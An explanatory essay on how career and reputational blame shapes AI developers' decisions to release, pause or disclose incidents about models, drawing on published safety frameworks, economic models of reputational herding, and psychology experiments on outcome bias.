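# How blame for visible bad outcomes affects safety decisions inside AI developers

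## The decisions, the errors and who gets blamed

AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that train large AI models and offer them to the public or to other businesses. Their leaders have to decide whether to release a finished model, whether to pause (stop or postpone a model's training for a time), and whether to disclose an incident, which means telling the public, the authorities or those affected that a model or its developer caused harm or nearly did. All three decisions came up in the second half of 2026. OpenAI slowed its training in August, as it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and disclosed six incidents in September. In November Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

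The people who make these decisions cannot know how they will turn out, but others will judge the decisions once the outcome is known. Even a careful release may end in a disaster that nobody could have foreseen, while a careless one may end well. If employers, journalists and courts look mainly at the result, decision-makers protecting their careers have a reason to choose the option that is easiest to defend, even if another would do more good on average. It is an open question whether this happens inside AI developers, and in which direction it would push them. Fear of blame might make people cautious, but it could just as well lead them to release a model when every rival has just done so, because they would not stand out.

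### Who decides

Most large developers publish a safety framework that sets out in advance how they will make these decisions. Its rules tie dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a model must have. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that another 11 companies had followed by early 2026 and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had built on the idea.

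OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical case. It covers three areas of capability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI) and sets two thresholds in each. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during training. OpenAI must halt further development of a "Critical" model until it has specified those safeguards. The upper threshold was hypothetical until September 2026, when the company announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

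Under the same framework, a release decision starts with evaluation teams, who measure what the model can do. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the results and recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides and accepts whatever risk remains. The chief executive also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them. Company leaders brief a safety committee of the board on safety evaluations for major releases, as OpenAI announced in 2024, and the board can reverse a decision. The organisation has been less stable than this formal process. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, and OpenAI disputes this.

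Anthropic divides the work similarly. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft a report on the risks of the company's models, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its mission. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when a comparison with rivals is a major part of the case for going ahead.

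Decisions to pause can fall to far more junior people. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff in the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Any OpenAI employee may flag a suspected case of model misbehaviour for disclosure, and the safety and alignment teams then review it, as Fried and Sabin (2026) describe in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. The company aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation; complex cases take longer. Staff who want to disclose a case but are overruled can take the matter to senior leadership.

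### Three levels of blame

Because so many people are involved, "blame" can mean damage to an employee's career, an executive's standing or the company's reputation.

If an evaluator's warning delays a launch by a month and no problem emerges, the evaluator is blamed for the delay. An evaluator who keeps quiet shares the blame for any later failure with everyone else who read the same results. Economists use the term "career concerns" for this incentive to appear capable to present and future employers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to make speaking up less risky. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports of non-compliance and promises to protect the people who make them. OpenAI checks for retaliation 30 to 45 days after it closes a case, according to AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative. Such rules can deter demotions, but they can do much less to prevent a reputation for raising false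 alarms.

Executives are exposed in another way, because the frameworks give the final decision to one or two identifiable people. A chief executive who overrides the advisory group bears the blame for a disaster alone instead of sharing it with the group, so the group's recommendation carries more weight in practice than under the formal rules. The same applies when the group recommends release and the chief executive would rather wait.

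The company's reputation matters to customers, journalists and recruits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that this pressure favours caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic, after which those companies became "much more interested" in the practice. He is describing the benefits of his own company's strategy, but the mechanism is plausible. Safety frameworks add to the pressure by giving outsiders a promise to judge the company against. Anthropic's earlier policy implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and Williams and Freund argue that this raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. Part of its justification was that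 the old rules had given it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. If that is right, a rule that increases blame for one decision can shift the distortion to an earlier, less visible one, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Blame may fall on one of the three levels and not the others. An employee may have moved to a rival before the harm becomes known, and a company may survive a scandal by dismissing the executive who approved the decision. So evidence that a firm suffers for its accidents does not by itself show what consequences the people inside it face.

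### Good decisions, bad results

Saying that blame distorts a decision requires a standard for what the decision would have been without the distortion. The usual standard is expected value, the average of a choice's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A choice can have the best expected value and still end badly, just as people who sensibly buy insurance usually pay the premium and never make a claim.

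Outcome-based accountability means judging and rewarding people by how their decisions turned out, while process-based accountability means judging them by how well they decided, given what they could know at the time. Judging by outcomes can be useful because outsiders can rarely see the process, so the result is often the best evidence they have, and because people who know that results count may take more care. But results also depend on luck, which an observer can easily mistake for skill or negligence. Psychologists use the term "outcome bias" for rating the same decision as worse because its result happened to be bad.

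AI developers mix process-based and outcome-based accountability. Anthropic commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own main procedures, and its policy expressly excludes substantive outcomes from that review. The review is process-based in form, although a company can follow every step and still reason badly. The same policy requires Anthropic to look back at certain decisions to use models internally and discuss whether they still appear reasonable given what has emerged since, which allows some hindsight. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Such documents would also record what the deciders knew.

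How much luck matters depends on which mistakes people can see. A visible error is a mistake whose harm people can observe and trace to a decision. An invisible error is a mistake that leads to a lost benefit or to harm that nobody can trace. The table shows what outsiders see in each case.

| | If released, the model would cause serious harm | If released, the model would cause no serious harm |
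|---|---|---|
| Developer releases | The harm and, if they can trace it, the company responsible | A useful product; a reckless release that got lucky looks the same as a sound one |
| Developer holds | A delay; nobody sees the harm it prevented | A delay; users do not know what they missed, though investors may notice lost ground |

The two cells in the bottom row look almost alike from outside, so a developer that holds gets little credit for being right and little specific criticism for being wrong. Instead, it gets a general reaction to the delay, which varies by audience. The table also simplifies the outcomes. A model that makes fraud slightly easier for thousands of people does harm that nobody may trace to its release. A developer that holds may see a rival's model cause the same harm anyway, in which case the delay prevented nothing.

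Disclosure does not fit the grid because it is a decision about whether to make an error visible. A developer that reports an incident is certain to receive some blame immediately. If it stays silent, it avoids blame unless the story gets out, in which case it will probably be blamed more, for both the incident and the concealment.

### A worked example

Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit of 5 units and carries a 4% chance of a harm of 200 units. The expected harm is 0.04 × 200 = 8, so release has an expected value of 5 − 8 = −3. Holding the model back has a value of 0, which is better by 3.

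Now suppose the decider thinks only about blame. Rivals have released similar models, so if harm occurs the decider can point to them, and the blame will be only 10. If the company holds, it will certainly lose ground, and the blame for that will be 2. The expected blame is 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 for releasing and 2 for holding, so the decider releases even though holding is better.

Then a scandal happens somewhere in the industry. Blame for harm rises to 100, and blame for holding falls to 0.5 because everyone now understands caution. The next model is safer. The benefit is still 5 and the possible harm still 200, but the chance of harm is only 1%, so release has an expected value of 5 − 2 = 3. The decider holds anyway, because the expected blame is 0.01 × 100 = 1 for releasing and only 0.5 for holding.

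Both are defensive decisions, meaning choices made because they are easy to justify afterwards, even though the decider thinks another option is better. Both are also conventional, meaning they match what comparable people or firms are seen to do in the same situation (assuming that in the second case the rivals have turned cautious too). A conventional choice can be bold or timid. Economists have separately modelled reputational herding, in which people copy others against their own evidence because being wrong alone damages their reputation more than being wrong along with others.

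On expected value, holding a model is right when its chance of harm is above 5 ÷ 200, or 2.5%. The decider's threshold is the blame for holding divided by the blame for harm, which is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%, before the scandal and 0.5 ÷ 100, or 0.5%, after it. So the decider wrongly releases models with a chance of harm between 2.5% and 20% before the scandal, and wrongly holds those between 0.5% and 2.5% after it. If blame for holding stayed at 2, blame for harm would have to be 80 for the decider's threshold to match the right one. A campaign to punish AI accidents more severely would therefore improve decisions up to that point and worsen them beyond it.

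The figures are invented, and nobody cares about blame alone. If the decider also cares about the true value of the choice, and gives a unit of that value some fraction of the weight of a unit of blame, they still release in the first case if the fraction is below about 0.53, and still hold in the second if it is below about 0.17. A decider whose fraction falls between those thresholds would therefore avoid the second mistake but still make the first, though some other figures would reverse that.

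A rival's release can change how much danger another release adds, as well as who gets blamed. If similar models are already on the market, one more may add little danger. If this reduces the harm in the first case from 200 to 50, release has an expected value of 5 − 2 = 3 and is the right choice. OpenAI allows for this. If a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, the company may adjust its own requirements, provided that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it says so publicly, and that its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. An observer who sees one developer follow another cannot tell from that alone whether it expected less blame or had correctly calculated that release was the right choice.

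### Where the blame comes from

Employers, the press, investors, regulators and courts all assign blame, but they see different things. A person's current employer knows the most about how they made a decision. Investors quickly notice when a developer falls behind its competitors, while journalists are more likely to have a story when harm has occurred or a document has leaked. Regulators may learn of errors that the public never hears about. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer that has signed the safety chapter must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. These reports go to the authorities, not the public, as The Next Web points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Model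 misbehaviour that causes no breach or measurable harm falls outside those categories, so the developer decides whether to disclose it.

Courts work more slowly and by a more explicit standard. In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. In principle the court judges the defendant's conduct by what the defendant could have known at the time, but only cases that ended badly reach court. To decide what reasonable care required, courts consider industry custom, among other things. A developer that tested its model for as long as its competitors tested theirs can offer that as evidence of reasonable care, while one that did something unusual has to defend the decision on its merits, perhaps before a jury that knows the outcome.

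Following industry custom only partly protects a defendant from liability. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though most of the trade did without them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may take fewer precautions than prudence requires. In 1947 Hand proposed comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, which is close to an expected-value test. By that test, the release in the first case above would be negligent whatever the rivals had done, since the burden of holding is 5 and the expected harm it avoids is 8. American courts have traditionally given custom much more weight when the defendant is a doctor.

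Industry custom among AI developers is new, and the published safety frameworks are an obvious place for a court to look for it. A firm that releases a model after the same tests most firms use has some defense against a negligence claim, while a firm that releases a kind of model most others withhold would find its decision harder to defend. Negligence law has no similar remedy when a developer wrongly withholds a model. The people who would have benefited have no injury they could sue over, and they usually won't know that they would have benefited.

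## Economic models of reputation and herding

The best-known statement of the problem is in John Maynard Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). Keynes describes long-term investors who manage other people's money and answer to a committee, a board or a bank. They have to act against average opinion, so they look rash. Success confirms the general belief that they are rash, and if they fail in the short run, which is very likely, they get little mercy. The lesson they draw, Keynes wrote, is that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

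Keynes did not explain why sensible employers would judge people this way. Economists began to model the question formally in the 1980s. The employers in these models have no outcome bias and draw the correct conclusions from everything they see, but people who want to impress them still make bad decisions.

### What employers learn from results

In 1980 the economist Eugene Fama argued that managers who care about their reputation will work hard even if nobody ties their pay to results. Holmstrom built a model to check this in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999, first written in 1982). A manager's output in each period is the sum of ability, effort and luck, and employers see only the total. At the start nobody knows the manager's ability, including the manager. Employers pay a wage in advance equal to the output they expect, so a good result in one period raises the wage they offer in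 the next.

Employers take each result and subtract the effort they assume the manager made, which leaves ability plus luck. Their new estimate of ability is a weighted average of this figure and their old estimate. The more they already know about the manager's ability, the less weight the new figure gets. If they start out as uncertain about ability as they are about one period's luck, the first result gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/3 and the ninth 1/10.

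Managers work hardest early in their careers, when results most affect employers' estimate of their ability. Employers expect the extra effort and allow for it, so it doesn't make managers look more able than they are, but a manager who worked less would look less able. Effort then falls towards zero as employers become sure of the manager's ability. If ability drifts over the years, employers keep learning about it, so managers keep making an effort. Fama's conclusion then holds if managers value future wages as much as present ones. If they value future wages less, they make too little effort.

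Judging people by results therefore does some good, since Holmstrom's manager would do no work at all without it.

Problems arise when managers choose risks, as in Holmstrom's second model, where a manager looks for investment projects and proposes one or none to their superiors. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the manager is able, and that the project succeeds 80% of the time under an able manager and 40% of the time otherwise. Success raises the probability that the manager is able to 0.67, and failure lowers it to 0.25. The project has a 60% chance of success, so the expected probability afterwards is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5, the same as before. The project is therefore a fair bet for the manager's reputation, however much it is worth to the firm. A manager who dislikes risk will refuse the bet and report finding no good projects. One who has to invest will look for a project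 whose failure would be easy to excuse.

The distortion is worse if the manager cannot prove how promising a project looked. In another of Holmstrom's examples, the manager privately learns how likely the project is to succeed if they are able, a figure that could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. (If they are not able, the chance of success is 50%.) The firm wants them to invest whenever the figure is above 50%. Employers cannot see the figure, so they judge a failure as if it had been 75%, the average for projects above that threshold. A manager with an even chance of being able then benefits from investing only if the figure is above 75%. Once employers realise this, they judge failures more harshly still, the manager raises the threshold to 87.5%, and so on. The only stable result is that nobody invests, even if managers do not mind risk.

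This extreme caution depends on the assumption that declining to invest leaves the manager's reputation unchanged. An executive who withholds a model while every rival releases one cannot be sure of this. Holmstrom also notes that managers who know that employers underrate them will take risks to prove their ability, and that risk becomes more attractive if rewards rise steeply with perceived ability. Suppose a promotion requires a reputation of at least 0.6. A manager at 0.5 has no chance of promotion if they decline the 80%/40% project and a 60% chance if they take it. A colleague at 0.7 already qualifies and would drop to 0.44 if the project failed, so is better off declining.

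### Copying the first manager

Holmstrom's manager decides alone. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) modeled managers who can see one another's decisions, and found that some will ignore important information of their own and mimic others. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) explain the model in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*. Two managers, A and B, face the same investment opportunity. Each may be able or not, and neither they nor their employers know which. Each privately receives a signal that the investment is good or bad. The signal is informative if the manager is able and pure noise if not. A decides first, and B decides after seeing A's decision but not A's signal. Finally, everyone learns whether the investment was good, even if neither manager made it, and employers reassess both managers.

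An example with invented figures shows why B copies. The investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and each manager has a 50% chance of being able. Able managers all receive the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, while the others' signals are separate coin flips. Suppose employers believe that each manager follows their own signal. The table gives the chance of each result for every combination of abilities, and then what employers conclude about B.

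| | Both right | Only B right | Only A right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both able | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Only A able | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Only B able | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Neither able | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Probability that B is able** | **0.65** | **0.53** | **0.13** | **0.46** |

The four combinations are equally likely, so each entry in the last row is the sum of the entries in the two rows where B is able, divided by the sum of the entries in all four rows. When both managers are right, for example, the entry is (0.80 + 0.40) ÷ 1.85 = 0.65.

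Now suppose A has invested and B's signal is bad. Nobody knows who is able, so each signal has a 65% chance of being right, halfway between 80% and 50%. The two signals cancel out, and the investment is again as likely to be good as bad. If B copies A, they will be right together or wrong together, and B's reputation will average (0.65 + 0.46) ÷ 2 = 0.56. If B follows the bad signal and declines, one of them will be right alone, and B's reputation will average only (0.53 + 0.13) ÷ 2 = 0.33, so B copies A.

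Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium, which is a situation where everyone does the best they can given what the others expect, and those expectations are correct. If employers expect B to be honest, B has a reason to be dishonest, so their expectation is wrong. B copying A regardless of B's own signal can be an equilibrium. Employers expect the copying, so they learn nothing from B's decision and leave B's reputation at 0.50. They would take any dissent as a sign of a contrary signal and put B's reputation at 0.33 on average, so B keeps copying. B could get the 0.56 only if employers expected honesty.

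In this example, disagreement damages a manager's reputation because two able managers never disagree. Once A and B have visibly received different signals, three equally likely combinations of abilities remain, and B is able in only one of them. An honest dissenter's average is therefore 1/3, no matter how accurate the able managers' signal is.

Being right alone (0.53) is better for B than being wrong in company (0.46), so Keynes's remark is not quite true in this case. But if the able managers' signal is right only 70% of the time, the figures become 0.47 and 0.53, and failing conventionally is better. The order switches at 75%. Below that, even able people are wrong so often that agreeing with someone else is better evidence of ability than being right. Able people's forecasts about the dangers of a new technology could easily be right less than 75% of the time.

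Copying does no harm on average if a good investment gains as much as a bad one loses, because opposite signals cancel out and B's expected value is zero either way. Copying does harm when the gain and loss differ. Suppose a good investment gains 10 and a bad one loses 15. A's good signal justifies investing, because 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 15 = 1.25. B's bad signal lowers the expected value to 5 − 7.5 = −2.5, so B should decline, but B copies A and invests. Now suppose a good investment gains 15 and a bad one loses 10, and A has declined after a bad signal. If B's signal is good, investing has an expected value of 2.5, but B declines, so the same motive that made B too bold in the first case makes B too timid in this one.

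Bikhchandani and Sharma point out that if many managers decide in turn, they all imitate the first. In the example, the group is right 65% of the time, no matter how many managers are in it. If each manager acted on their own signal instead, an observer of a large group could go by the majority's choice and be right almost 80% of the time.

Going first is also riskier than following, although the average reputation is the same for both. Since everyone knows that B copies, employers judge A only on being right or wrong, and A's reputation rises to 0.62 if right or falls to 0.29 if wrong. B's stays at 0.50 either way. Bikhchandani and Sharma suggest that B's imitation gives A some protection too, but that would work only on employers who had not realised that B would have copied A whatever A chose.

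The assumption that employers always learn the truth fits investments better than AI models. If A and B both withhold a model, employers can judge B only by B's agreement with A. If they assume honesty, they rate B at 0.60. Copying a decision to withhold is then slightly more tempting than copying a release (0.60 against 0.56), because nobody can discover the mistake.

### Whether able people must see the same signal

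In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein argued that managers would herd only if able managers tended to make the same mistakes. Ten years later, in a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this condition is necessary only in a special case.

Suppose able managers receive separate signals, each right 80% of the time. Employers then learn nothing about B from A's success or failure. They estimate the probability that B is able at 0.62 if B is right and 0.29 if B is wrong. When the two managers' signals conflict and the investment is equally likely to be good or bad, this estimate averages 0.45 whether or not B copies A, so B has no reason to copy. This is the result Scharfstein and Stein had in mind, but it holds only if the investment has exactly a 50% chance of being good before anyone acts.

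If that chance is 60%, two conflicting signals cancel out and leave it at 60%. After A invests, a B with a bad signal averages 0.48 by investing and 0.42 by declining, so B follows A even though able people no longer share a signal. If A declines and B has a good signal, B invests, because investing is still more likely to turn out right. In this version B makes whichever choice looks more likely to be right on the public evidence, which is not always the choice A made. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that as more people decide in turn, herding eventually becomes certain, whatever the starting odds.

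Shared mistakes still matter in some situations. If A and B are working on unrelated decisions, B has a reason to care what A did only if able people's signals are linked. Such a link also makes it harder for confident people to dissent. Suppose B has private grounds for thinking that they are able. By Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas, B can safely contradict A in the original example if B puts the probability of being able above 0.67, compared with 0.55 when signals are separate. Evaluators at different AI developers run similar tests on similar models and read the same research, so they may well share blind spots, and a lone dissenter among them would then need more confidence.

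Self-confidence only partly solves the problem. If confident people can gain by dissenting, some people with no grounds for confidence will contradict their predecessors to look confident too. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this "antiherding". Like copying, it is inefficient, but because it produces too much disagreement rather than too little.

### Copying and caution without blame

People also copy one another for reasons unrelated to reputation. In an information cascade, as Bikhchandani and Sharma explain it, each person wants only to make the right choice and treats earlier choices as evidence. Suppose people decide in turn whether to invest, and each has a private signal that is either good or bad. The first person follows their own signal. The second does the same if their signal agrees with the first person's choice, and tosses a coin if it conflicts. If both invest, the third should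 invest even with a bad signal, because the first person's good signal cancels it out and the second person's was probably good. The fourth therefore learns nothing from the third's choice and is in the same position, as is everyone after them.

Cascades can easily be wrong. If each signal is right 55% of the time, the group settles on the wrong choice 43% of the time, hardly better than the 45% error rate of one person deciding alone. Cascades are also fragile. Everyone knows how little evidence they rest on, so a small piece of public news can end one.

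A third possibility is what Bikhchandani and Sharma call "spurious herding", in which people make the same choice because they reacted to the same public information, without copying anyone. They think it may be impossible to distinguish this from real imitation by looking only at people's choices, and that distinguishing between motives for imitation would require data on people's private expectations.

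The reason for copying affects which remedy will work. Bikhchandani and Sharma imagine people who care about everyone else's results as much as their own. Such people would follow their own signals against the apparent majority for longer, purely to let others know what they had seen, and this would make the group more likely to choose correctly. A developer that withholds a model while others release theirs might inform its rivals in the same way, even if its own decision was mistaken, although publishing the test results would tell them far more.

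Caution can also be sensible when no one is herding. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, considers firms that can estimate the value of an innovation only with error. Suppose the average innovation is worth 4 less than carrying on as before, and a firm estimates that a particular one is worth 2 more. If the estimation error varies as much as the value of innovations does, the firm's best guess should be halfway between the two figures, at −1, and it should reject the innovation. An employee who had seen only the estimate of +2 might accuse the managers of protecting themselves. Rasmusen adds that the more successful a firm already is, the higher the estimate it should require before adopting an innovation.

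### Who conforms and who stands out

The models so far treat managers as much alike. Zwiebel (1995), in *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, allows for differences in ability and finds that most managers may turn down an innovation that is better than the industry standard, in that it is at least as likely to reach any given level of performance. They do so because employers judge managers by comparing them with one another. Managers who follow the standard all have the same luck, so employers can subtract it. A manager who innovates has separate luck, which employers cannot distinguish from ability.

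Suppose a board dismisses any manager whose measured performance is below 50. If a manager follows the standard, the board measures their ability with a typical error (standard deviation) of 5 points. Innovating adds 3 points to performance but raises the error to 15. A manager with an ability of 60 has a 2% chance of dismissal if they follow the standard and a 19% chance if they innovate, so they follow the standard. A manager with an ability of 40 will almost certainly be dismissed if they follow the standard, but has a 32% chance of keeping the job if they innovate. A manager with an ability of 95 is very unlikely to be dismissed either way, so they can innovate and gain the extra 3 points.

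The pressure to conform is strongest for people with middling reputations. The same pattern appears in the Scharfstein and Stein example if employers' initial view of B varies while A stays at 0.5. Dissenting lowers B's reputation by an average of about 0.08 if B starts at 0.9, 0.17 if B starts at 0.5 and 0.05 if B starts at 0.1. But economists disagree about how reputation affects herding. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a model in which people with a high reputation copy less, because they trust their own information more and a bad outcome hurts them less. It notes that earlier research reached a different conclusion.

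Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, suggest why the same person might be too bold at first and too conservative later. In their model, a manager runs a project over time and wants to look like a fast learner. Able managers get better information, so they change their plans more in response to it. To look able, a new manager therefore changes plans more than the evidence justifies. Later, a big change would amount to admitting that earlier decisions rested on poor information, so the manager stops responding to news. This result does not depend on managers disliking risk or on promotion thresholds.

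If Prendergast and Stole's model applied to an AI developer, a newly appointed head of safety would overreact to their first set of test results, whether alarming or reassuring, while a veteran would stick to a threshold that the evidence no longer supports. Holmstrom mentions that firms more often complain of the opposite, that their younger managers avoid risk too much. In his account employers watch whether a project succeeds, while in Prendergast and Stole's they watch how quickly the manager reacts.

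### Seeing the decision or its consequences

Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) shows that whether seeing more helps employers judge their employees depends on what they see. Letting employers see the consequences of a decision usually encourages employees to get it right, but letting them see the decision itself can encourage employees to do whatever able people are expected to do.

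Suppose withholding a model is the right choice in 70% of cases. Half of all experts are able and always know the right choice, while the others are as likely to favour release as holding. No expert knows which group they belong to, and the board sees their recommendations but never learns whether they were right. Able experts would recommend release 30% of the time and the others 50%, so the board will put the probability that an expert is able at 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.38 if they recommend release and 0.7 ÷ 1.2 = 0.58 if they recommend holding. Experts who want to seem able will then all recommend holding, and the board will lose the benefit of their knowledge and learn nothing about who is able. If release were the right choice in 70% of cases, they would all recommend release.

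If the board learns only whether the recommendation was right, it rates experts at 0.67 when they are right and at 0 when they are wrong. Recommending release gives an expert whose evidence favours it a 56% chance of being right, so the expert recommends it. Experts in this example are also honest if the board sees both the recommendation and whether it was right.

Outsiders judging a decision to withhold a model are like the board that sees only the choice, which is the harmful case. Under process-based accountability, employers would also see B's signal, so they would not have to guess it from B's choice, and B would have much less reason to copy.

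*Asset Price Dynamics When Traders Care About Reputation* (Dasgupta and Prat, 2004) models fund managers who value profits as well as reputation. At first they may trade on their own information. As trading continues, the price of an asset gets closer to its true value, so using private information becomes less profitable. The damage to a trader's reputation from betting against a strong trend and losing does not shrink in the same way, so traders eventually stop using their own information, even if they care only a little about reputation. This may not carry over to AI safety, because the harm a dangerous model can do does not shrink when the industry agrees that it is safe. A decision-maker who cares about that harm still has a strong reason to dissent.

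### What the models predict

Together the models suggest five predictions that researchers can check, and they have already tested some of them on financial analysts.

1. People copy the choice that most of their visible peers have made, even when their private evidence favours another. The private evidence is the important part, because similar behaviour on its own has too many other explanations.

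2. Insecure people copy more. They may be unsure of their own ability, or have a job or reputation that one conspicuous failure could cost them.

3. Some outsiders gamble. People whom employers underrate or are about to dismiss gain little from conforming, and may choose something unusual even if it is worse on average.

4. The pull is towards convention, and is cautious only when the convention is. If blame made AI developers more cautious regardless of what their rivals were doing, Scharfstein and Stein's model would not explain it. Holmstrom's might, but only where holding back was the safe choice for a person's reputation.

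5. Following is cheaper than going first. Decision-makers should therefore tend to wait for someone else to move and then act close together, whether the move is a bold release or an unusual pause.

The models cannot show how large these effects are, and most leave out sincere concern about the result. In the worked example with uneven stakes, B gives up 0.22 of reputation by being honest and causes an average loss of 2.5 by copying. If B cares about that loss at all, high enough stakes will make B honest. Stakes ten times as large require only a tenth as much concern. People who decide whether to release a dangerous AI model may believe that the stakes are enormous, and a model that includes only career concerns would then overstate how often they conform. But someone who sincerely cares about safety may conform on one decision to keep their influence over the next.

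The managers in these models also cannot talk to each other. B cannot show A the bad signal, ask for another test or write a memo that would protect B later, as people in a real company can. No one can conceal a result either. Economists study that choice separately, in models of voluntary disclosure.

The judges in these models are also simplified. They care only about how able the decision-maker is, so they treat a wrong decision that kills people as no worse than one that wastes money if both are equally strong evidence of incompetence. Real courts, journalists and the public also respond to the size of the harm.

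## Experiments on judging decisions by their results

Unlike the employers in the economic models, real people may not allow correctly for luck when they judge someone by results. Psychologists test this by describing a decision to people, along with everything the decision-maker knew at the time, and changing only the outcome.

In these experiments, the judges have to know as much as the decider did. Baron and Hershey (1988) point out in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* that a result is fair evidence about a decision for anyone who knows less than the decider. When judges know as much, any influence the result still has on their judgment is outcome bias.

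### One operation, two endings

Baron and Hershey gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. The students rated each decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Baron and Hershey reminded them to judge only the quality of the thinking.

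| Decision | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses heart surgery | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient chooses heart surgery | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician chooses liver surgery | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Patient chooses liver surgery | 1.05 | 0.35 |

Across all the matched cases, students rated a decision 0.70 points higher on average when it succeeded than when it failed. Every student saw both versions of each case, some distance apart. They gave both versions the same rating in 46% of pairs, often because they remembered their earlier answer. They rated the success higher in 44% of pairs and the failure higher in 9%.

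Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven gave higher ratings after successes. Four of the eight wrongly believed that the result had not affected them.

The students might have suspected that a physician whose patient died had operated badly. A later experiment, with 29 students, ruled this out by having other hospital staff perform the operations. These students also predicted each physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, as if patients would use the scores to choose a doctor. Physicians with good results scored 3.4 points higher, even after Baron and Hershey excluded the students who thought results should count. The difference is small, but career concerns depend on this kind of prediction.

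The same ratings show that the students favored physicians who ordered a useless test, and this effect was much larger than the effect of luck. In one case a woman has a 5% chance of having a cancer, and she and her physician agree to treat it immediately only if the chance reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but also give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients, so a positive result would raise the chance only to about 17%. The X-ray has costs and risks and cannot justify treatment, so the physician should not order it. But the students gave physicians who ordered it about 76 points for competence and those who did not about 47. A physician who ordered the X-ray and missed a cancer scored 75, while one who skipped it and had a healthy patient scored 49. The students had all the figures but probably did not do the calculation. An AI developer might similarly escape some blame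 by running an impressive but uninformative safety test before a release, if observers cannot tell what the test is worth.

In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 111 students imagined that a fellow student was choosing decks of cards for both of them, with $20 each at stake on every draw. After two wins, 18 of 56 became more willing to let the other student choose again, and one became less willing. After two losses, 5 of 55 became more willing and 20 became less willing.

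Baron and Hershey also tested whether people judge a decision by what would have happened otherwise. In one case, a man chose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from 30 to −30, students gave him 7.5 if he gambled and won and −6.5 if he gambled and lost. If he took the $200, they gave him 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. Over all the gambles in the experiment, the result of the rejected option had about half as much influence as the result of the chosen one. When a developer withholds an AI model, observers rarely learn what releasing it would have led to, so even this weaker effect may disappear. The students also rated the man higher for turning down a winning gamble than for taking it and winning. This suggests that caution is easier to defend, though the students were not necessarily making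 a mistake, since someone who dislikes risk can sensibly prefer the certain $200.

### A larger replication

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people recruited online. They registered their main hypotheses and methods in advance, and each participant read only one version. On average, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, and the patient's decision 1.76 and 0.90. These differences are 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large.

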